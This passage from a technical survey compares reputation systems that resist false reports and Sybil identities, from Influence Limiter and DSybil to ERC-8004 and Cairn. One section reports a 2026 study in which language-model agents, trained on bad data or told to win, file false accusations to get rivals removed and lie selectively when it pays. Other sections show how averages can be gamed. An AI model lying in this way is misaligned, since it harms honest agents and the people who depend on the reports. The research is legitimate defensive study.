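Because of the balances, the harm that one identity does over any sequence of reports can exceed the good it does by at most *c*/*n*, so *n* identities together can do at most *c* of net damage. Resnick and Sami call such a system (*n*, *c*)-robust. The bound doesn't depend on how many reporters are honest. Sacrificing one identity to build up another doesn't help the attacker. If D makes Q's prediction worse by 0.05 and C repairs it, C gains exactly what D loses, so their combined power to do harm doesn't change.

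Handling reports in order also deals with copying. If B repeats A's report after A has moved the prediction, B barely moves it and earns almost nothing. A reporter that wants to maximize its influence does best by reporting honestly, so the caps don't create a new reason to lie.

However, the bound limits only total prediction error, and an attacker may care far more about one job than the rest. C can gain influence by reporting accurately on twenty cheap jobs, then use it to mislead Q about the contract it wants S to lose. Q's total error would be no worse than if C had never reported, but Q would still have lost a good supplier. Q can reduce this problem by multiplying each error by the value of the job, so that C's accurate reports must first benefit Q by as much money as its misleading report later costs.

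The limiter also scores a report only by its immediate effect. If C's report hardly changes the prediction for S but changes how Q interprets later reports, Q will blame the later reporters for any resulting errors. Resnick and Sami compare this to a trader in a prediction market who misleads other traders to profit from their mistakes. They consider the threat worse in recommender systems, which usually combine ratings by a well-known formula, so an attacker can calculate in advance how its rating will affect later predictions. They also leave selection bias to future work, so C loses nothing by giving a false warning that Q heeds.

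### What protection costs honest newcomers

Q could be perfectly safe by ignoring every report, so Resnick and Sami also measure how much useful information the limiter discards. They prove that the information lost from each honest reporter, summed over everything it reports on, is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*).

The logarithm appears because a good reporter's balance can grow in proportion to its size each time, so a smaller starting allowance delays the reporter but doesn't hold it back forever. With *c* at 1, raising *n* from 20 to 20,000 raises the natural logarithm only from 3.0 to 9.9. Protecting against a thousand times as many identities therefore loses about 3.3 times as much information per honest newcomer.

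Resnick and Sami also proved a matching lower bound. In the worst case, any (*n*, *c*)-robust method must discard an amount of information proportional to log(*n*/*c*) from each honest reporter. Their argument uses attackers that report at random. If a thousand identities guess the answers to yes-or-no questions, about one will get the first ten right, and if a million guess, about one will get the first twenty right. Until an honest reporter has a longer record than luck could produce, Q has to limit its influence as strictly as a lucky guesser's.

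The track record a newcomer needs grows without limit as the number of identities does. To resist an attacker with unlimited identities, a system of this kind would therefore have to ignore honest reporters altogether, which would make it useless.

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, nevertheless describes a defence against an unlimited number of identities over time. The system recommends objects such as news stories or shared files, and users can vote for an object but not against it. The number of bad objects a user ends up with is at most proportional to *D* log *M*. Here *M* is the largest number of Sybil identities that vote on any one object, and *D* is the smallest number of honest voters who together have voted for a large share of the good objects, such as 60 per cent.

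This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the loss still grows without limit as *M* increases. DSybil benefits from an assumption about honest voters. On real recommendation sites, a few very active people cast a large share of the votes, so *D* tends to be small. The user can also accept any good object, whereas Q needs information about S in particular.

DSybil also stops voters from gaining a user's trust, even by voting correctly, when that user already gets enough help from the voters it trusts. This prevents Sybil identities from building up weight by endorsing objects that everyone already knows are good, but it denies trust to some honest voters.

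Using a year of data from the news site Digg, Yu, Shi and colleagues calculated that about 12 per cent of recommendations would be bad even if each story had 10 billion Sybil votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure would be 4 per cent for a user who had been on the system for a month when the attack began. To limit the number of Sybil votes, the system requires each voting identity to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week once an object has too many votes. An attacker would then need a million computers to maintain 10 billion identities.

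### When reporters rarely meet the same agent twice

The Influence Limiter needs Q to hear from the same reporter many times, but in a very large community, Q may never hear from most reporters again. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a guarantee for this case. Users receive proposed interactions one at a time and accept or reject each one, and an accepted interaction has a payoff between −1 and 1. The protocol works even if most users are malicious, and its guarantee doesn't require repeated meetings or resources of constant quality.

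Christiano's 2014 version of the paper sets out the method and the bound. A central planner keeps a table of the probability that it will let each pair of users interact. Every probability starts at 1, so at first the planner lets every pair interact. After each interaction, a learning algorithm uses the payoff to propose two kinds of change. A "join" raises the probabilities within a group, and a "cut" lowers those between groups.

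The planner doesn't have to identify the honest users. If they were doing much worse than they would by dealing only with each other, one simple change, connecting them to each other and cutting them off from everyone else, would help them a great deal. The learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed change of this form, so a shortfall that large can't persist.

The benchmark is what the honest users would have earned if they had always accepted interactions with each other and refused all others. With *N* users in total and *T* proposed interactions, their expected total payoff falls short of that benchmark by at most a constant times

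(*N* *T*²)^(1/3)

The shortfall per honest user is proportional to *k*^(2/3)/α, where *k* is the number of interactions per user and α is the share of users who are honest. It doesn't depend on the size of the community. It grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so eight times as many interactions halve the average shortfall per interaction. The bound holds simultaneously for every group that follows the protocol, including groups with different tastes. Christiano also proved that no protocol can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times √(*NT*), because honest users must take some losses to find out who is dishonest.

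The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Identities and communication.** Users have identities that others can verify, can broadcast messages to everyone, and share a source of random numbers. A trusted central party could provide all three.
- **Honest conduct.** Honest users follow the protocol and report their payoffs truthfully. An honest user could gain in the short term by understating a payoff, so the protocol assumes honesty and doesn't reward it.
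- **Balanced payoffs.** One side of the interaction is a resource that doesn't care who uses it, or the two users can pay each other, or honest users expect equal payoffs from dealing with each other.
- **One interaction at a time.** Each result is available before the next decision.

The 2016 version guarantees near-optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user, but constant here means only that the number doesn't grow with the size of the community. Christiano's discussion of possible improvements implies that, under plausible conditions, the 2014 bound becomes useful only after tens of thousands of interactions per user. The planner must also solve a large optimisation problem, which would be difficult to spread across independent agents. It determines only whether Q should accept S, not which of a hundred suppliers Q should choose.

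Sybil identities remain a problem because each extra malicious user adds to the permitted damage. Christiano acknowledges in his dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), that enough of them could still do great harm. He suggests charging an entry fee and redistributing the money so that new malicious users leave the honest ones no worse off. He also proves tighter bounds for cases where the planner knows a network of relationships and few of the honest users' connections are to dishonest users.

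### Language-model agents that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt tested reporters that have a motive to lie and can choose when to do so. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, published in July 2026, language-model agents compete under a set of rules and can report each other for breaking them. An agent that the system removes earns nothing for the rest of the run, so a false report can eliminate a rival. The study has three simulated environments:

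- **Social media marketing.** Each of 16 to 64 agents advertises a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbot competition.** Pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules forbid harmful or deceptive answers.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and collapses if they catch too many. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

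Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents in four ways. They trained one kind on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the environments. They gave the other three kinds instructions ranging from winning at all costs to deliberately misusing the reporting system. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and they repeated every setting with eight random seeds.

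Ye and Steinhardt began with a system that removed any agent as soon as someone reported it. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the trained bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good ones did, without being taught to. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, since removing a greedy fisher leaves more fish for everyone else. They take this difference as evidence that the agents lie when lying benefits them. Bad agents instructed to win at all costs were less selective about when they lied, and in the fishing environment their false reports removed most of the agents within three rounds.

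### RepVote and EscRepVote

The next system, Checked, uses a small language model, the *verifier*, to examine the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. Checked does not penalize reporters for false reports, so Ye and Steinhardt also tried Backfire, which removes any reporter whose report the verifier rejects. Backfire punishes a single honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying.

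RepVote instead keeps a reputation for each reporter, based on its *v* valid and *f* invalid reports:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. The verifier examines the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. The system then updates the reputations of everyone who contributed to the score and resets it. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check with a single report, which an agent with a poor record can't do.

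An agent can keep a passable reputation under RepVote by mixing valid and false reports. EscRepVote responds by making each false report more costly than the one before. The first counts as *k* invalid reports, the second as 2*k*, the third as 3*k*, and so on:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2)

Suppose C has filed 2 valid and 2 false reports. Its reputation under RepVote is 4/7, or 0.57. EscRepVote, with the penalty factor *k* at 3, counts the two false reports as 3 + 6 = 9, which lowers C's reputation to 4/14, or 0.29.

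The next table gives the number of valid reports an agent needs to keep its reputation at a newcomer's level. The middle column is for a system that counts every false report three times but doesn't raise the penalty.

| False reports | RepVote | Each false report counts triple | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that files 300 reports can therefore make 100 of them false under RepVote, 42 under the fixed triple penalty, and 9 under EscRepVote without falling below a newcomer's reputation.

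Growing penalties are much better at stopping repeated lies than at stopping a single valuable one. If C has filed 18 valid reports and no false ones, its first lie lowers its reputation only from 0.95 to 0.83. The verifier in this system may also catch the lie, but Q has no such check when it relies on C's word.

### Results across twelve settings

Ye and Steinhardt tested the systems in twelve settings, combining three environments with four kinds of bad agent. In each setting, they scored a system by comparing the share of rule-breakers it removed over the run with the share of compliant agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. In the table, "Naive" is the system that removes every reported agent.

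| System | Settings in which it came first | First or second | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 6 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 11 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

No system came first in every setting. Backfire came first most often, and it did especially well against agents instructed to misuse reporting, because those agents filed so many false reports that Backfire quickly removed them. But in the chatbot environment with trained bad agents, it did worse than chance. EscRepVote never removes an agent for reporting, so it is slower to punish liars but doesn't remove honest reporters for their mistakes. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. It also used less of the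 verifier's time than Checked in eight settings.

EscRepVote beat RepVote in ten settings, which supports the growing penalty, but small differences between scores mean little. In the one setting where EscRepVote came third, the top three scores were 3.38, 3.26 and 3.25. When Ye and Steinhardt reran some settings with four seeds instead of eight, EscRepVote's score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 in one and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 in another. Those reruns compared penalty factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7. A factor of 3 was best in six of nine settings, and a factor of 1 was best in none.

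### The cost to honest reporters

Under EscRepVote, the reputation of any reporter that keeps making mistakes at a steady rate eventually falls to zero, however low that rate is. This is because the credit for valid reports grows in proportion to the number of reports filed, while the penalty for errors grows with the square of that number. The table shows an honest reporter that is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

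| Reports filed | Invalid reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

After about 100 reports, this reporter has no more influence than a newcomer, and after 1,000 it has much less. The system therefore penalises the most active honest reporters. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to show much of this effect. Giving old errors less weight over time would help these reporters, but a liar could then wait for its penalties to shrink.

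An invalid first report also lowers a newcomer's reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, whereas under RepVote it would fall only to 0.50. The newcomer then needs six valid reports to get back to 0.67, but taking a new identity would restore its reputation at once. The simulations don't test this tactic, because no agent can join during a run or return after removal.

The experiment also differs from Q's situation because an automated verifier supplies the outcomes. The system can therefore check an accusation even if it leads every agent to avoid the accused. But a reporter's record is then only as accurate as the verifier. The verifier in these runs was a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which received only the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason. If it misses a real violation, the system penalizes the honest agent that reported it.

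Ye and Steinhardt scored the systems by using a second, larger model to decide which agents had actually broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and tended to miss violations. They acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could try to deceive the verifier, which their experiments don't cover. Their mathematical analysis considers a single agent that lies at a steady rate, not a group that coordinates its reports or an agent that times its lies according to its reputation.

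## Comparison with systems that add up ratings

Track-record weighting works only if Q keeps meeting the same reporters. *Feedback aggregation* avoids this requirement by combining everyone's ratings of a target into one score, without checking any rater's reports against later outcomes. The auction site eBay has long done this for human traders, and developers have recently built similar systems for AI agents.

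### The Beta Reputation System

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) gave feedback aggregation a statistical basis. After each transaction, the two parties rate each other and send the ratings to a central server. A rating is a pair of numbers, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction, so a partly satisfactory transaction might count as 0.5 of each. The server totals the pairs and applies the formula that TRAVOS later used for direct experience, (good + 1)/(all + 2).

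A designer can also discount old ratings. If the server keeps 90 per cent of the old totals at each new rating, the score of a target with a perfect record levels off at 0.92. The server can set the size of each rating, for example in proportion to the value of the deal, so that a rater can't gain influence by entering huge numbers.

Jøsang and Ismail's most relevant option here is discounting, which gives more weight to raters with a good reputation of their own. If a rater has *g* good and *b* bad ratings, its report of *r* successes and *s* failures counts as

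2*gr* / ((*b* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*g*) successes

and the same expression with *s* in place of *r* gives the failures. However, *g* and *b* describe how the rater behaves in its own dealings. Suppose C is an excellent supplier with 20 good ratings and no bad ones, while A is a mediocre supplier with 3 of each. C's false claim of 10 failures then counts as 6.25 failures. A's true report of 8 successes and 2 failures counts as only 0.73 and 0.18. The estimate for S from these two reports is 0.19, because the server has treated good work as evidence of honest reporting.

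A good reputation can also be part of a fraud. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand.

### Removing raters who disagree

The original system has no defence against a rater who lies. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added one in 2004, which Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen describe in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*. The server draws a beta curve from each rater's own counts and cuts off a small area at each end. If the pooled estimate for the target falls outside the remaining range, the server drops that rater.

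With a cut-off of 1 per cent at each end, A's 8 successes and 2 failures give a range from 0.43 to 0.96. C's 0 successes and 10 failures give a range from 0.001 to 0.34. The table shows the results when Q relies on reports alone and other reporters repeat either A's figures or C's.

| Reports about S | Pooled estimate | Reporters removed | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three like A's, one like C's | 0.60 | C | 0.78 |
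| One like A's, one like C's | 0.41 | Both | 0.50 |
| One like A's, three like C's | 0.21 | A | 0.03 |

The filter works well in the first row. In the second row, the pooled estimate falls between the two ranges, so the server drops both reporters and has no evidence left. In the third row, two more reporters repeat C's lie. This brings the pooled estimate close enough to the lie for all three liars to pass, and the filter removes the only honest report. Without the filter, the estimate would have been 0.21, so the filter makes the error worse.

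TRAVOS would handle the third row better because it weights A and C by their track records. Its estimate is 0.52 if the two extra liars are newcomers and 0.64 once they have records as bad as C's.

A large number of honest ratings can also make the filter misclassify buyers. Zhang and colleagues consider a seller with 500 positive ratings and no negative ones, whose pooled estimate is 0.998. A buyer who has rated this seller once, positively, has a range that ends at 0.995. The server therefore classes the buyer as dishonest, even though the buyer agrees with everyone else. It does the same to buyers with two or three positive ratings.

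### The filter against TRAVOS

Teacy and colleagues used their simulated market of accurate, noisy and lying reporters to compare TRAVOS with the filtered Beta Reputation System. The agents asking for reports had no direct experience of the targets but had up to 200 past dealings with each reporter.

Those past dealings made no difference to the Beta Reputation System, because it keeps no record of its raters. TRAVOS learned from them, and matched or beat the Beta Reputation System whenever some reporters lied. When all 20 lied, both systems did worse than always guessing 0.5, but TRAVOS had the smaller error.

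The filter did slightly better than TRAVOS when all the reporters were noisy and the asking agent had fewer than ten past dealings with each. The difference was statistically significant. This is probably because random errors partly cancel when a system adds reports together, whereas TRAVOS pulls every unfamiliar report towards 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two systems in a different market, with 90 buyers and 6 sellers over 60 days. A few buyers left and joined each day. The researchers measured how well each system identified dishonest buyers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is always wrong. TRAVOS did better overall. The filter was close to chance when half the buyers lied and much worse than chance when most did. In a longer run with half the buyers lying, the filter eventually labelled almost everyone dishonest, as in the second row of the table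 above.

With 30 per cent of buyers lying, though, the filter did much better than TRAVOS for the first ten days. Buyers had not yet dealt with enough sellers to judge one another's reports, while the server could compare everyone's ratings from the start. After about 30 days, the filter's results began to worsen because the growing pool of ratings caused it to reject honest buyers, and it fell behind TRAVOS.

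TRAVOS's ability to spot dishonest buyers fell almost to chance when sellers were honest at first and then started cheating. A buyer's report that was true when it was made no longer matched later outcomes, and TRAVOS counted the mismatch against the buyer even though it was the seller who had changed. The same problem affects any system that judges reports by later outcomes, unless it allows for the age of the report.

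The best performer was Zhang and Cohen's own method, which combines a rater's private and public reputations:

trust in rater = *w* × private reputation + (1 − *w*) × public reputation

The private part compares the rater with the buyer's own experience, and the public part compares it with other raters. The weight *w* rises as the buyer's experience grows. Even this method's performance dipped when 40 per cent of buyers lied, because it still relied on the public part.

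The comparison isn't entirely neutral. Zhang and colleagues tuned their own method and TRAVOS for the best results, but used the recommended settings for the filter. They also describe TRAVOS's accuracy score as the mean of the beta curve, whereas the original uses the area within a bin, so their version may behave differently.

### ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents

In the simulations, researchers choose how many reporters lie. A registry that AI agents already use gives some idea of the proportion in practice. The registry uses ERC-8004, a standard for identifying and rating agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many computers. It has been running since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines its records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. By then, the three chains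 had 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback.

The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores feedback, and the validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main networks during their study.

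A piece of feedback contains a number and up to two tags identifying what the number measures. Any account can submit feedback, except the rated agent's owner or authorised operators. An agent such as Q names the reviewers and tags to include, and the contract returns the plain average of the matching ratings rather than storing an overall score. According to the specification, averages over all reviewers are vulnerable to Sybil identities. The design therefore relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, which they could do using each reviewer's track record.

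Xiong and colleagues concluded that the registry could not yet serve as a trust signal. Part of the problem is that the same field holds scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. Choosing a single tag doesn't always help. On Ethereum, the 19 entries tagged "review" have a median of 4 and a mean of 36.5, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, all 2,946 entries tagged "trade" are 0. For agents registered on more than one chain, the researchers found no significant correlation between scores on different chains.

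A plain average is also easy to move. To change an average from *m* to τ when there are already *n* ratings, an attacker needs only one entry with the value

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

If S has ten ratings that average 80, a single entry of −800 brings the average to 0. The contract accepts values as large as 10^38 in either direction, so a long history does not protect an agent. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would have reduced the average to 0.

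Limiting entries to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this attack, but an attacker could still add several extreme ratings. Ten ratings of 100 would raise S from 80 to 90 and cost less than three cents in total on Base. Most agents have far fewer ratings than S, and the median agent on each chain needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90.

The table gives the main measurements for each chain.

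| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
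| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Almost none of the feedback refers to a real transaction. Reviewers might have paid for a service without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually use. The amounts at stake are still small. The median agent has received $0.70 in payments, but that is 259 times the cost of submitting a rating.

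To find Sybil identities, the researchers traced which account first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. This evidence is circumstantial, because unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same exchange or platform. However, members of the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same tags, which supports the suspicion.

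Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged feedback was removed, that feedback had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish whether the flagged feedback caused financial losses.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) describes the first 10,000 agents on that chain about ten weeks after the launch. They had received 980 pieces of feedback from 197 addresses. One automated address had submitted 645 of these, nearly all about whether agents were online or trustworthy. Even if an automated monitor is honest, a system that adds up its ratings would present one party's opinion as the view of many.

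Liu also found that only 13 of the 197 addresses had rated more than one agent. Q could not have judged the other 184 by their ratings of other targets, because they had given none. Track-record weighting would therefore have had little data to use either, except on a few very active reviewers.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each tag, limits on each reviewer's influence, proof that a dealing took place, a cost that rises with influence, and a standard test for Sybil groups. They also suggest replacing the mean with a median or with an average that leaves out extreme values. These changes would make aggregation harder to manipulate, but a median still follows the majority: with one report like A's and three like C's, the median success rate is 0. The recommendation closest to a track record is a deposit that a reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes its feedback.

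### Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared service on which agents rate websites, software tools and other agents. An agent looks up a resource before using it and submits a rating afterwards. Each rating has a score *s* from 0 to 1 and a weight *w* of up to 1 for the strength of the evidence. Direct use normally has a weight of 1, and inspection without use has a weight of 0.5.

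Cairn keeps a beta distribution for each resource, with parameters α and β that both start at 1. When a new rating arrives, the service first reduces whatever they have gained above 1, halving it for every three days that have passed. It then adds *ws* to α and *w*(1 − *s*) to β. If *n* is the amount of evidence that remains, the published score is

score = *c* × α/(α + β) + (1 − *c*) × 0.5, where *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3)

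Here *c* is the confidence, and Cairn reports it with the score. A resource that nobody has rated has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, so an agent can tell it apart from one with average ratings. A single rating of 0 lowers the score of an unrated resource only to 0.46.

However, this limit applies to each rating, not each rater. Suppose A and C each enter their reports about S as ten separate ratings, all at about the same time. S then has a score of 0.42 with a confidence of 0.87. If two more raters repeat C's entries, the score falls to 0.23 and the confidence rises to 0.93. C alone could bring an unrated target down to 0.18 by entering ten zeros.

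Cairn's formula does not account for who submitted a rating or how accurate that rater was before, and raters choose the weight of their own evidence. Decay removes old ratings whether they are true or false, but C can renew its lie every few days.

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations in which agents chose partners, saw whether the partners' answers were correct and rated them. When the raters were honest, the scores of unreliable agents were within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. The system also detected 95 per cent of agents that gave good answers at first and later switched to wrong ones.

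The system's resistance to dishonest raters depended on most raters being honest. Some agents rated every other agent 0, regardless of what had happened. The system almost never misclassified honest agents as bad while these raters were a minority, but it misclassified nearly all honest agents as the dishonest raters approached half the population. Groups that rated their own members highly and everyone else poorly also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

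A rater that gives everyone a bad score is easy to identify from its track record. Honest agents in the simulation saw good results from partners that these raters had scored 0, so each agent could have learned to ignore the liars, however many there were, but Chard and colleagues didn't test this.

In tests of Cairn, the way agents used scores affected what the system could learn. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified persistently wrong agents almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is the best possible score.) When agents favoured partners with higher scores but still sometimes tried others, F1 was 0.94. When they refused all partners below a fixed score and confidence, it fell to 0.07, because nobody was collecting evidence about the rejected agents. Systems that add up ratings can therefore still have the problem that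 a bad report stops agents from collecting the evidence that would test it.

Chard and colleagues also used Cairn's rating guidelines to assess 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model judged about three comments by each agent. Its scores had almost no correlation with the votes those agents had received from other users. Median "karma", the site's running total of votes, was 117 for agents with low scores and 116 for those with high scores. A second model largely agreed with the first, but neither checked its judgements against the results of any dealings. The test suggests that a high vote total may measure popularity, even if nobody lies.

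In Cairn, a small language model writes a rating after each use of a tool, so rating takes little effort. This should help with the shortage of ratings that held back earlier systems for web services. But agents that use the same model as a judge may make the same mistakes, and those mistakes won't cancel when the service adds the ratings together.

### When adding up ratings is the better choice

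Adding up ratings suits large communities whose members rarely meet twice, if most raters are honest and form their opinions independently. Suppose S succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and Q asks 20 reporters about it. The honest ones report 8 successes and 2 failures, and the liars report 0 successes and 10 failures. The last column assumes that Q has ten relevant outcomes for each reporter, and that the results match those of A and C in the worked example.

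| Reporters | Filtered Beta Reputation System | TRAVOS, no records | TRAVOS, ten outcomes per reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 honest, 6 lying | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 6 honest, 14 lying | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

When most reporters are honest, the filter gives the right answer at the first meeting, while TRAVOS still has a noticeable error after ten outcomes per reporter. The filter is almost completely wrong if most reporters are dishonest, whereas TRAVOS improves as it records more outcomes. Q's choice between them depends on how confident it is that most reporters are honest, and on whether it will meet them often enough to find out.

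Adding reporters helps only if they are independent. If 30 per cent of a population lies and Q picks reporters at random, the chance that liars make up at least half of the group is about 16 per cent for a group of 5, 5 per cent for a group of 20 and 0.2 per cent for a group of 50. This calculation no longer applies if one party can create as many reporters as it likes. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, flagged reviewers had written more than nine-tenths of the feedback, so most of a larger sample would still have come from them.

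Adding up ratings is also reasonable when someone controls who can rate. A company could limit false ratings, without tracking anyone's accuracy, by letting each verified customer rate each purchase once. Q could then use the pooled score for new targets and switch to its own weights for reporters it comes to know, as in Zhang and Cohen's method.

### What outcome-based weights would require from a registry

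Q could in principle download the public feedback from ERC-8004 and calculate its own reporter weights. To do so, it would need the following information:

- **A lasting identity for each reporter.** The registry records the reviewer's address, but a new address costs almost nothing.
- **The time of each report.** Q must know that the report came before the outcome. The blockchain records this, and withdrawn feedback remains visible, so C can't delete its mistakes.
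- **A shared definition of success.** Q can't compare a reviewer's 4 with its own result unless it knows the scale and the kind of work.
- **The result of a dealing.** Proof of payment shows that money changed hands, not whether the service was any good. Sybil identities can also pay each other.

Even with complete records, Q could judge only reviewers who had rated agents that Q had also used. The average reviewer on Base rated 9.3 of the 28,592 rated agents. If Q had dealt with 20 of those agents, and everyone chose at random, fewer than 1 per cent of reviewers would have rated any of the 20. Real users concentrate on popular services, so the overlap would probably be larger, but Q could still not judge most reviewers.

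The registry could increase the overlap by publishing outcomes from many agents. But an outcome that another agent publishes is itself a second-hand report, and C's allies could publish false outcomes to support C's record. The outcomes would have to come from someone Q has reason to trust.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a format for such records in markets where agents do software work. Each entry lists the agent, the task, how the work was checked, the result, the time, the strength of the check and any later dispute. A review by an expert who tries to break the software counts for more than an automated test. The system keeps separate records for different kinds of work, so an agent with 500 successful debugging jobs doesn't automatically qualify for a security audit. The same separation would make sense for reporters, since C might judge debugging well and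 security badly.

Chishti and colleagues propose a design but report no experiments, and the design moves part of the problem to the people or programs that do the checking. Expert reviewers disagree, automated tools raise false alarms, and a checker may conspire with the agent it checks. They therefore suggest assigning checkers at random, having others repeat important checks, and weighting each checker by its reliability over time.

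## Comparison with systems that pass trust along chains

Q can learn about strangers by adding up everyone's ratings of them, or through acquaintances in a *web of trust*. For example, Q trusts A, A trusts B, and B has dealt with S. Q can follow this chain to find B and question it directly. The agents along the chain can also pass B's opinion back to Q, and Q then discounts it for each link.

### Finding witnesses by referral

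Yu and Singh's agents use chains to find witnesses. Q first asks its neighbours, the few acquaintances it contacts regularly, about S. A neighbour that has dealt with S reports its experience. Any other neighbour can name agents that might know more, and Q chooses which of them to ask. A chain ends when an agent answers or has nobody to suggest, or when the chain reaches its maximum length.

In one simulation of 100 agents, chains could have up to six links and each agent could suggest up to four others. At the start, an asking agent found about 10 per cent of the witnesses. The agents began in a ring, each with four nearby neighbours, so six links led to at most 24 of the other 99. As agents replaced neighbours with more useful acquaintances, the share of witnesses found rose to about 50 per cent after 15,000 cycles.

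An intermediary can influence whom Q hears from. If Q's only route to S's customers runs through C, C can refer Q to its accomplices and leave out A. Yu and Singh's witness weights would reduce the accomplices' influence after their reports proved false. Q can also lower C's sociability rating, which measures the quality of C's referrals, and stop using C as a neighbour.

### How trust fades along a chain

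If agents pass opinions along the chain, Q needs a rule for discounting them. *Subjective logic*, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *p* good and *n* bad experiences, belief is *p*/(*p* + *n* + 2), disbelief is *n*/(*p* + *n* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*p* + *n* + 2).

Let *b*₁, *d*₁ and *u*₁ be the parts of Q's opinion of A as a reporter, and *b*₂, *d*₂ and *u*₂ the parts of A's opinion of S. The standard rule, as Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) describe it in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, gives Q this opinion of S:

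belief = *b*₁*b*₂

disbelief = *b*₁*d*₂

uncertainty = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁*u*₂

Distrust of A becomes uncertainty about S, because a bad reporter's praise is no evidence that S is bad.

Suppose Q has found 8 of A's reports accurate and 2 inaccurate, and A has had 8 successes and 2 failures with S. Both opinions are then 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The table shows A's opinion after Q discounts it, and the result if the chain had more intermediaries with equally good records.

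| Opinion of S | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Dealings it counts for | Estimate for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Q's, through A (two links) | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Q's, over three links | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| Q's, over four links | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.57 |

Although every reporter in this chain is right 80 per cent of the time, ten dealings reported through four links carry less weight than a single dealing. Long chains are therefore more useful to Q for finding witnesses than for judging targets.

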